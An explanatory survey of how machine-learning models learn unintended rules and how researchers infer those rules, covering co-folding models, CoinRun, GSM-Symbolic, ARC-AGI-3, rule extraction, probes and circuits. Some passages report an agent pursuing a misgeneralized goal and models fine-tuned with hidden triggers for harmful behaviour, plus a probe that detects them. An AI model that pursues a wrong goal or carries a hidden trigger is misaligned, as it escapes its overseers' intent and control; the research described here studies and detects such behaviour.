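A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape, and many drugs are small molecules, called ligands, that fit into a pocket in the protein. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold3, the best known of these models, placed the ligand within 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position in 80.5% of cases, or 93.2% when the user specified the pocket. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports these figures but notes concerns that the benchmark cases may overlap with the training data.

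The intended rule is to put the ligand where physical forces would hold it. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by changing the pocket so that the ligand should no longer fit. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven of its amino acids touch the ATP, and the researchers replaced all eleven in three ways:

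- Removal: they used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which takes away the chemical groups that grip the ATP.
- Packing: they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket.
- Inversion: they gave each position an amino acid with very different size and polarity, for example a large one in place of a small one.

They also ran physics simulations to check what should happen. The simulated ATP was in the pocket 61% of the time with the original protein, 42% after removal, and never after packing or inversion. Removal is therefore a weak test, since a model that leaves the ATP in place may be right. Packing and inversion are much stronger tests.

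AlphaFold3 and three similar models from 2024 all kept the ATP in the same position after removal. After packing, two still put it entirely inside the filled pocket, and the other two moved it but kept it nearby. After inversion, the models again put it in the original site. Some predicted structures had physically impossible overlaps between atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the researchers repeated the test on a protein and ligand that were not. Three of the four models placed that ligand correctly in the original protein, and they left it in nearly the same position after every alteration.

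To see how widespread the problem is, Masters and colleagues made the same three kinds of change to 285 protein–ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold3 on them. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly in the original protein stayed in the same position after the pocket changed. AlphaFold3's confidence score did little to identify these errors. Among predictions scoring above 80 out of 100, 78% matched the ligand's true position in the original proteins, and 42% to 52% still matched that position in the altered ones.

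The learned rule seems to be closer to "put the ligand where similar proteins bind theirs". Masters and colleagues suggest this is because most co-folding models look up related proteins and use their sequences and structures as part of the input. CDK2 has about 300 amino acids, so replacing eleven probably leaves the search results unchanged, and most of the input stays the same.

The models did react to some changes. In another test, the researchers added methyl groups one by one to glucose, which weakens its binding to the protein. In simulations, unmodified glucose was bound 91% of the time, compared with 81% with one methyl group and 6% with two. Chai-1 placed the glucose outside the pocket after the first group was added, which was probably too early, while Boltz-1 kept it near the pocket even with every group attached. Few natural proteins are as heavily altered as those in these tests,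 so the results don't give an error rate for ordinary drug research. They do show that a model can score well on benchmarks without having a reliable rule for whether a molecule binds at all.

### An agent that runs past the coin

A model that takes actions can also fail by keeping its skills but using them for the wrong purpose. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights so that its actions earn more reward. The agent earned a reward only for collecting the coin. The levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

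The intended rule was to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It could have learned either "move right" or "go to the wall", so the researchers made the wall passable to tell the two rules apart. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which supports "move right".

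An agent of this kind also has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and is the closest thing the agent has to confidence in its plan. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was highest near the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin did not discernibly affect it. The estimate therefore did not indicate that the agent was about to miss its reward. The critic and the part that picks actions had also learned different rules. In the test with the passable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going.

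Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and distinguish it from cases where an agent stops doing anything sensible. They consider it potentially more dangerous, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in tests where the coin had been moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

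The failure was harder to fix in a similar maze game, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Another approach is to let the agent adapt after training. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that continued learning in levels with moved coins and learned to go for the coin, although it received no reward information there. All of these repairs depend on someone noticing that the coin's position matters. That is easy in a game with one coin, but the designers of a more complicated task may not know which features always appear together.

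### The same problem with new names and numbers

A language model that can solve a word problem should also be able to solve it with a different name, food or set of numbers. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that Mirzadeh and colleagues built from school mathematics problems, tests this with templates. In one of them, a cook peels 6 shrimps a minute and fries 30 in 10 minutes, and the model must work out how long it takes to peel and fry 90. Peeling takes 90/6 = 15 minutes and frying takes 90/30 × 10 = 30, so the answer is 45. With 180 clams, 12 peeled a minute and 45 fried in 7 minutes, the same steps give 15 + 28 = 43.

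Studies of this kind usually test a random sample of variations. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) instead searched for difficult ones. They collected 200 of a model's correct answers to variations of a template. For each new answer, they averaged the model's internal activations and measured how far this average was from the averages for the correct answers. Their search changed one name or number at a time, kept the variations with the greatest distances and continued from those.

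The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the variations. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, accuracy fell by 9.7% from the original problems to random variations and by 17.6% to those that the search explored. For the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 2.2% and 9.0%. The most robust model, Llama-3.1-70B, lost only 2.3% even on the search's variations, although it got more than half of the hardest 5% wrong. Random sampling shows how often a model fails on a typical variation. The search's figures are not ordinary failure rates, because the search shows how bad the worst variations are and selects variations by how unusual the model's answers to them look.

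Mondorf and colleagues think the drops occur because the models rely on superficial cues, and perhaps because the original problems leaked into the training data. But the learned rule is less clear here than in CoinRun. At moderate distances, the models typically made small arithmetic mistakes, which suggests that some variations have harder numbers. At large distances, their reasoning was often badly wrong.

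The models' own confidence was almost useless for spotting the errors. The researchers measured how often each signal ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, where chance gives 50%. For Llama-3.1-8B across three sets of problems, the results were:

| Signal | Wrong answer ranked as more doubtful |
|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model's own words were to it) | 44–48% |
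| Self-certainty (how concentrated its word predictions were) | 54–56% |
| Difference in wording from correct answers | 70–78% |
| Distance of activations from those for correct answers | 74–80% |

So the model's activations contained a useful warning that its output probabilities did not. Detecting this warning required 200 known correct answers for the same template, which a user with a new kind of problem will not have.

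Mondorf and colleagues took variations that Llama-3.1-8B had got wrong and divided them into three groups by distance. Further training on the hardest group raised accuracy on new templates from 69% to 83%, while the same amount of training on the easiest group raised it to 73%. All seven models in the study date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how often the best current models fail on such problems.

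### Can current models handle unfamiliar tasks?

These cases don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Researchers chose most of the inputs because they expected models to fail on them, and many of the models are now two or more years old. Tasks that nobody had seen when the test began are a better measure of the newest models' progress.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models on small turn-based games. A model gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. People can solve all of the games, but when the benchmark launched in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

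Scores changed greatly within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard setup.

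The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported that turning on these two features raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on them. Some of the model's apparent inability to handle new rules was therefore a memory problem. Similarly, some of the apparent failures on record weather came from scoring an average as if it were a prediction of the extreme.

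The gains are still large on both setups, and they are evidence that the best models can handle unfamiliar tasks. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it was not winning by trying everything. It kept notes on the positions of objects, the effects of controls and planned sequences of moves, in a compact shorthand of its own. It appears to have worked out the games' rules while playing, which the models of early 2026 could hardly do on this benchmark.

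Working out a rule during a task is different from having learned the right rule in training. An ARC-AGI-3 player sees what each action does, so it can discard a wrong guess. If it runs to the right-hand wall when the goal is a coin, the level doesn't end and it can try something else. The skin-lesion classifier, AlphaFold3 and the cyclone models had no such opportunity. They answered from rules fixed in their weights, and nothing in the input revealed that the answers were wrong. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore little evidence of whether a model would notice a misleading ruler in a photograph when it has only one attempt.

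The games are also more clearly defined than most real work. ARC Prize points out that they have a narrow format, predictable mechanics and definite goals, and does not consider a near-perfect score proof of human-level general intelligence. Developers have been able to study the public games since March, so the format is no longer new even if the test games are. Moving the coin in CoinRun distinguishes between two rules that both won before the move. The ARC games are not designed to make that kind of distinction, because they reward any strategy that wins efficiently.

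## How can a rule be inferred from a model's behaviour?

One way to find a model's rule is to choose inputs, record the answers and look for a description that fits them. This needs little or no access to the weights, so outsiders can try it on a commercial model. But many rules fit any limited set of answers, just as many rules fit a model's training data. Every method therefore assumes that the rule has a certain form, such as a decision tree or a formula, and can only find rules of that form.

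### Inputs that separate the candidate rules

If the rule is probably one of a few known candidates, the quickest test uses a diagnostic set, a collection of inputs for which the candidates lead to different answers. Examples include the sentence pairs that exposed BERT's word-overlap shortcut and the CoinRun levels with a passable wall.

Suppose a bracket model might follow the equal-count rule, the nested rule or a first-symbol rule, which answers true whenever the string begins with an opening bracket. All three answer true to `(())`, so that string is no help. These three strings separate them:

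| String | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `())(` | true | false | true |
| `)(()` | true | false | false |
| `((()` | false | false | true |

If a model answers true, true, false, its behaviour matches the equal-count rule. The answers false, false, false match the nested rule, and true, false, true match the first-symbol rule. The answers true, false, false match none of the candidates, but they do match a combined rule, "true if the counts are equal and the string begins with an opening bracket". A diagnostic set can therefore also show that the list of candidates was incomplete.

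Li and colleagues found similar models when they grouped their 270 models by their answers to 1,000 disputed strings. A small third group judged those strings by the first symbol. These models could not have used the same rule on familiar data, where it gets half of the false cases wrong. All of these models had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Li and colleagues suspect that a mechanism from early in training survived, and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

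An average score could easily have hidden the pattern. Among disputed strings with ten brackets of each kind, 55% begin with a closing bracket, so a model that judges them by the first symbol gets 55% right under the nested rule. That score looks like guessing, even though the model applies the same test to every string.

Someone still has to propose the candidate rules, and *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2023) automates part of this work. Its program fills in templates such as "if the object is a car, the proportions of the box around it lie between a and b", choosing a and b so that 98% of the training data satisfy the rule. It then counts how often a model's predictions break the resulting rules, and on one task it found about 158,000 violations. A violation shows that the model has missed a regularity in the data, but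 it doesn't show which rule the model follows instead.

### Decision trees and if-then rules

Without a list of candidates, a program can build a rule from the model's answers. This is called rule extraction, and the simpler model that it produces is a surrogate. The basic version has four steps:

1. Collect inputs, usually from the training data.
2. Label each one with the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.
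3. Fit a decision tree or a set of if-then rules to these labels.
4. Compare the surrogate with the model on inputs held back from step 3.

The usual measure in the last step is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two agree. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) defines it for a model f, a surrogate r and a set of inputs X as

F(f, r, X) = 1 − (number of inputs in X on which f and r disagree) / (number of inputs in X)

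A surrogate that copies all of a model's mistakes therefore has perfect fidelity but imperfect accuracy.

*ReasonX* (2026) gives a typical example, in which a surrogate decision tree with at most three successive splits matched a much larger model's predictions on 92.1% of held-out cases. A deeper tree would match more often but be harder to read. The surrogate used education, whereas a tree of the same depth fitted directly to the data relied on age, so extracting the surrogate revealed something about the model that the data alone would not have.

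A surrogate can also miss a very simple rule. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on lists of ten numbers between 0 and 1. The correct answer was yes if exactly one of the first two numbers was above 0.5, and the other eight numbers were irrelevant. The network was 96.6% accurate, but the tree-building program found no usable rule in its answers and scored 53% fidelity. Such programs add one question at a time, and here no single question appears useful, because knowing only that the first number is above 0.5 leaves yes and no equally likely.

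Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues got around this by also using the network's hidden units. Their method fits rules that predict the network's answer from the activations in each hidden layer. It then fits rules that predict, from the original inputs, whether each of those rules' conditions hold. It pools the resulting input-based rules and predicts by vote. Fidelity rose to 91.4%, probably because some hidden units already combined the two relevant numbers. But the surrogate needed 87 rules on average to approximate behaviour that one sentence nearly describes. On four medical and physics tasks, using the hidden units improved fidelity by at most two percentage points. On a task with 26 possible answers, the method did worse than a plain tree until the researchers added the inputs as an extra layer.

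Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to larger networks in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*. For each class, they find the hidden units that respond to at least 95% of its examples and are specific to it, then trace which units in the layer below contribute most to them. They turn each of these units into a yes/no condition by choosing an activation threshold, and record every combination of conditions that the class's training examples produce. The class's rule is that an input must match one of these combinations.

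| Network | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Average combinations per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (test images) | 97.64% | 89.38% | about 1,640 |
| ResNet-50 on photographs | 76.13% | 71.27% | 236 |

These accuracies only partly determine fidelity. For digits, they imply agreement of between 87% and 92%. For ResNet-50, agreement could be anywhere from 47% to 95%, depending on how often the rules and the network make the same mistakes. Geng and colleagues also masked areas of the photographs to see which parts switched each condition off, and gave the conditions names. One resulting rule is "nose and ears and legs means English Springer", which fits all 892 Springer images they checked. Other breeds have noses, ears and legs too, so the names must leave out something that the hidden units detect.

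A model may have no readable rule. *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) searched several networks for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". Generally, only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate. Chaining rules through all the layers is risky because errors in one layer feed into the next.

### Finite automata

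For models that read sequences, researchers often assume that the rule is a finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads each symbol, and accepts or rejects the sequence based on the state it ends in. For example, two states are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of ones.

Recurrent networks seem well suited to rule extraction because they read one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, called the hidden state, after each. In the early 1990s, Giles and colleagues showed that grammar rules could be recovered from such networks, as *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) recounts. In 1996, Omlin and Giles split the range of each hidden number into equal intervals, dividing the space of hidden states into boxes. Their method starts from the network's initial state, feeds in each possible symbol, records which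 box the new hidden state falls in, and repeats this from each new box. The boxes become the automaton's states.

The number of boxes grows quickly. With two intervals per number, eight hidden numbers give 256 boxes, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Later methods grouped similar hidden states into clusters instead. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) explains that transitions between clusters can conflict, because the same symbol may lead from one cluster to two different ones.

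*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) refines its groups of hidden states during extraction instead of fixing them in advance. It uses L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton through queries about whether particular strings are acceptable and whether its current hypothesis is correct. Running the network on a string answers the first kind of query. To answer the second, the method compares the hypothesis with a rough automaton built from the network's hidden states, which initially puts them all in one group. If the two automata classify a string differently, the network's output shows which is wrong. L* then revises the hypothesis or, if the rough automaton is wrong because its grouping is too coarse, the method splits a group.

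Some of the networks in this study scored 100% on both training and test data without learning the intended rule, and the method found strings that they got wrong. In effect, it builds a diagnostic set without a list of candidates. The method does not guarantee that the final automaton matches the network everywhere, and for some networks the automaton grows past 30,000 states.

Extraction can also succeed completely. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) reports results for seven simple languages often used as tests. With 300 training strings, the method found the correct automaton in every run for six of them and in three of five runs for the seventh.

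These languages suit the method because finite automata can define them, but no finite automaton can define the language of balanced nested brackets, because the nesting has no depth limit. To check strings of up to 40 brackets, an automaton needs 22 states: one for each surplus of opening brackets from 0 to 20, and one for rejection. It would wrongly reject 21 opening brackets followed by 21 closing ones. A network that also handles longer strings correctly would have perfect fidelity with this automaton up to length 40, but would disagree with it on some longer strings.

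### Formulas

When a model outputs a number, the rule may be a formula, and symbolic regression searches for one. The user supplies building blocks, such as the input variables, constants, addition, multiplication and powers. A typical program generates many random formulas, measures how closely each matches the model's outputs, and keeps those that are accurate and short. It alters and recombines these over many rounds, adjusts their constants, and reports the best formula of each length.

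For example, suppose a model predicts a force of 36 at distance 1, 9 at distance 2 and 4 at distance 3. Both 36/r² and 11r² − 60r + 85 fit these predictions exactly. The search would select the first because it is shorter, but that is not evidence that the model uses it. At distance 6 the formulas give 1 and 121, so the model's prediction there would show whether either is right.

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) applied symbolic regression to parts of a network trained on dark matter simulations. The resulting formula predicted out-of-distribution data better than the network did. This is useful for physics, because the formula may be closer to the real law. But it describes the network less accurately, because it does not reproduce the network's out-of-distribution errors.

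### Programs

A computer program can express any of these forms of rule, but there are far too many programs to try them all. An alphabet of ten symbols gives 10²⁰ strings of length 20. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest likely programs. The model generates up to five Python programs from 100 labelled examples. The method then runs each program on another 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

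One test of program search used parity tasks, where the label depends on whether certain positions in a string of 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s. In the hardest version, the label depends on ten unknown positions out of 100, which leaves about 17 trillion possible sets. Identifying nine of the ten positions gives predictions no better than guessing, so a learner that improves by small steps has little to guide it. Networks trained in the ordinary way on the 200 examples scored between 48.6% and 54.3% on the four parity tasks. Program search with GPT-5 Thinking scored 100% on all four when the model could run code while forming its proposals. When it could not run code, it solved only the version in which every position counts.

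Asking for a program also helped. The same model scored 79% on the ten-position task when it could run code but had to give labels directly. Program search scored only 50.1% on labels derived from SHA-256, a function designed to look random.

A short program needs surprisingly few examples because there are relatively few short programs. If someone could check every program in order of length and keep the first that fits all m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate would be at most

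(L ln S + ln(2L²/δ)) / m

where L is the length of the correct program and S the number of symbols in the alphabet. With L = 20, S = 10, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 5.7%. It applies only to new inputs from the same source as the examples.

Singhal and colleagues recover the rule behind the labels, which is the intended rule. To find the rule a trained model learned, one would have to replace the labels with that model's answers, and the choice of inputs would then matter a great deal. Singhal and colleagues also trained a small network on 100,000 examples of the ten-position task, which it fitted perfectly, but it scored only 50.7% on new strings. In a search for a program that explains the network's answers on the training strings, the parity program would have 100% fidelity, yet it would agree with the network on only about half of new strings.

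### The model's own account

With language models, another option is to ask the model to state the rule. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned models on examples that never stated the rule behind them. One model was trained only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and could then identify the city as Paris. Others were trained only on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function, and could then write its definition. The models did this unreliably, especially when they were smaller or the rules were complicated.

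Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) did the same with habits of behaviour in *Tell me about yourself*. After fine-tuning on risky economic choices, a model described itself as risk-seeking, and one that had learned to write insecure code said that its code was insecure. They also trained models to change their behaviour only when a particular trigger appeared in the input. The models could sometimes tell that they had a trigger, but could not ordinarily say what it was, which is the detail that matters most for predicting how they will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

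Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made the test more precise by fine-tuning models to choose between options such as flats or holidays using randomly chosen weights, for example how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The models could report these weights fairly accurately, and further training made their reports more accurate. The experimenters could check the reports because they had set the weights. When nobody knows the rule, a model's report is only a hypothesis to test against its behaviour. A report can also be wrong about how the model reached a correct answer, as Claude's was when it explained how it adds numbers.

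### Fidelity on familiar and shifted inputs

A high fidelity score can be as misleading as a high test score because both depend on the inputs used to measure them. Suppose a bracket model follows the equal-count rule and its surrogate follows the nested rule, so they disagree only on the disputed strings. If 1% of familiar inputs are disputed, fidelity is 99%, but it falls to 20% on inputs from a new source where 80% are disputed, even though neither the model nor the surrogate has changed.

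Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, observed this in transformers trained to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They made simplified copies of the models by compressing the numbers that determine where one attention head attends. With only four dimensions left, a copy made nearly the same predictions as its original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the originals were still almost always right, but the copies' predictions often differed from theirs, so anyone relying on a copy would have underestimated the original.

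A different simplification, which restricted the head to its highest-scoring position, matched the original even on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting. In models trained on Java code, Friedman and colleagues simplified one head that helps to repeat earlier words. For such words, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% of the time in unfamiliar programming languages.

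For numerical outputs, a common measure of fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network on California house prices, excluding the areas with the lowest and highest incomes, then fitted a straight-line formula to its predictions. R² was about 0.65 on familiar incomes and 0.29 on the lowest tenth. On the highest tenth, the network was much less accurate, and the formula predicted actual prices better than the network did, but R² was again about 0.65 and so did not reveal the drop in accuracy.

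The choice of inputs matters even when a surrogate only has to explain one decision. Such surrogates usually learn from slightly altered copies of the original input. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), most of the copies lay some distance from the original, where the surrogate agreed with the model more closely. The average agreement score was correct for those copies but overstated agreement near the original. The paper recommends also checking agreement at the input itself and in any region where people intend to use the explanation.

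Measuring fidelity does not require correct labels, so anyone who can query a model can compare it with a surrogate on invented or unusual inputs, including ones whose right answer nobody knows. It is harder to think of the inputs that matter.

Some researchers now require more than agreement between a rule's answers and the model's. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) accepts a rule as a stand-in for a model only if it passes four tests. The rule's probabilities must correlate with the model's at 0.85 or more, its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the model's, and its answers must agree with the model's well beyond chance. The rule must also still match the model after the researchers disable the parts of the network that the rule does not mention. This last test can expose a rule that gives the right answers but leaves out parts of the network that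 the model depends on.

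## How can a rule be found inside a network?

Anyone who has a model's weights can record and change its activations while it runs. Some methods for doing this show only that the network contains a piece of information. Others show that a component affects the output. The most demanding methods test whether the network's internal steps match those of a particular rule.

### Reading information with probes

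A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a bracket model tracks how many brackets are open. She can run the model on many strings, record one layer's activations h after each symbol, and label each record with the number of open brackets at that point. She then trains a linear probe, Wh + b, to predict this number, adjusting only W and b, not the network. If the predictions are accurate on new strings, the layer contains information about the count.

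A flexible probe may only be memorising its examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, training the same kind of probe on random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels. A probe that scores 95% on the real property and 60% on random labels has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scores 90% on random labels, the selectivity is only 5 points, and the 95% is little evidence that the network represents the property.

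Even if a selective probe can decode information from a layer, later layers may not use it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a language model in which moral framing was easy to decode from the activations but had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

Amnesic probing tests for use by deleting the information. If w is the direction that a yes/no probe reads, the researcher replaces h with

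h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which removes the part of h that lies along w. For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). If the model then does worse at its task, the deleted information probably contributed, although the deletion may have damaged something else as well. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information, or it may have a second copy elsewhere.

Probes can still be very useful for detection. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger switches on. They built a detector from the difference between the model's average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. According to Barez and colleagues, the detector scored above 99% at separating triggered from ordinary inputs, where chance is 50%. It did not show how the trigger works.

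### Changing activations and watching the output

Ablation disables part of a network, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average. If the output gets worse, the network probably relied on that part. But the part's activations may never be zero in normal use, so the change in output may instead come from giving later layers inputs they don't normally receive.

Activation patching replaces activations in a model's run on one input, the base, with activations from its run on another, the source. For example, the base could be the common test sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". In the source, Mary gives the apple, so the answer is "John".

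A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and researchers often measure the difference between two logits. Suppose the logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than the logit for "John" in the base run and 3 lower in the source run. If copying one attention head's activations from the source run into the base run reduces the difference from 3 to 1, the head accounts for 2 of the 6 points between the runs.

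The choice of source affects what the test measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if the source contains a random new name, the experiment tests the choice between the right name and a random one, which is a different task from telling Mary and John apart.

### Searching for circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. A well-known example continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, the model should predict C. In small two-layer transformers, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also records that B came before it. A second head, called an induction head, attends to the position whose record matches the current token, B, and so finds C.

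Researchers found that circuit largely by hand, but programs can now search for them. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time and discarding those that barely change the result. This needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the effects:

effect of a connection ≈ (slope of the output measure with respect to the connection's activation) × (difference in that activation between the two inputs)

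Two forward passes through the network and one backward pass estimate the effects of all connections at once. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, so it can miss a connection whose effect is flat near the base input but large further away. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points between the two inputs. Other methods learn which connections they can remove without changing the model's behaviour.

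A circuit is necessary if disabling it ruins the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything else is disabled. Mueller and colleagues measure sufficiency on a scale they call faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is a logit difference and "nothing" means that every component is disabled. If the full model scores 5, the circuit 4 and the disabled model 1, then f = 3/4. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that the components left out may handle edge cases. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in unusual inputs. A list of attention heads also shows where a computation happens without saying what rule it follows.

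### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Single units are often hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that rewrites a list of activations h as a much longer list a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs h from it:

a = ReLU(W₁h + b₁),  ĥ = W₂a + b₂

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A typical training objective is to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …), where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries. Each entry of a is called a feature. For each token, the output is therefore a short list of active features with their strengths. People, or another language model, look at the texts that activate a feature most and give it a name such as "French cities". The name is a guess about what the feature responds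 to.

A transcoder has the same form but imitates the computation of an MLP, the block of ordinary units that follows the attention heads in each layer of a transformer. It predicts the block's output from the block's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Circuit Tracer, a method that Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025, replaces a model's MLPs with such a transcoder and draws an attribution graph for one prompt. The nodes are mainly the active features. Each edge's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target feature through the intervening layers. If a feature has activation 2 and the connection has strength 0.4, it contributes 0.8 to the target. For a prompt about the language people speak in Paris, a graph might have edges from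 "Paris" to "France" and from "France" and "language" to the answer "French".

The main advantage of such a graph is that it describes intermediate steps nobody had to propose beforehand. But the transcoder only approximates the original MLPs, so some of the real computation may be missing. The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why a head took information from one position instead of another. People have to prune or group large graphs before they can read them. Each graph covers a single prompt, so finding a rule requires comparing many graphs and then checking the result by intervening in the original model.

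### Testing a rule with causal abstraction

Causal abstraction begins with a candidate rule, written as an algorithm with named intermediate variables, and tests whether the network carries out that algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it using a mapping τ that translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm A is an abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every intervention that sets some activations I to values i,

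τ(N with I set to i, run on x) = A with τ(I) set to τ(i), run on τ(x)

In other words, changing the network and translating the result must give the same outcome as making the translated change in the algorithm.

Take a model that must say whether an item costs between L and U dollars. A natural candidate algorithm computes two true-or-false variables, "above L" and "below U", and answers yes if both are true. To test whether some part of the network stores "above L", a researcher copies that part's activations from a source run into a base run. This is an interchange intervention. The algorithm predicts what should happen:

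| Base input | Source input | Answer after copying "above L" |
|---|---|---|
| L=5, U=10, price 7 (yes) | L=8, U=10, price 7 (no) | no |
| L=5, U=10, price 7 (yes) | L=5, U=6, price 7 (no) | yes |
| L=8, U=10, price 7 (no) | L=5, U=6, price 7 (no) | yes |

In the first row, "above L" is false in the source because 7 is less than 8, so copying it into the base should change the answer to no. This swap is weak evidence by itself, because copying the source's final answer would have the same effect. The second row separates the two explanations. The source's answer is no but its "above L" is true, so the base answer should stay yes. In the third row, both inputs have the answer no, but the base is below U and the source is above L, so the combination should produce a yes, which would be hard to explain if the researcher had merely copied an answer.

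Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. If it does so after 184 of 200 swaps, IIA is 184/200 = 0.92. This score should be compared with a baseline, because an intervention that does nothing can score 0.5 if the algorithm predicts no change for half of the swaps.

### Distributed Alignment Search

A variable may be spread over many units, in which case copying any one of them fails. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer true only if both are 1. Rounded to two decimals, its hidden units are

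h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂,  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers true if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It gets all four possible inputs right. Suppose we guess that h₁ stores the first input. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), copying the first input should make the answer true. But the source has h₁ = 0.60 and the base has h₂ = 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the network answers false.

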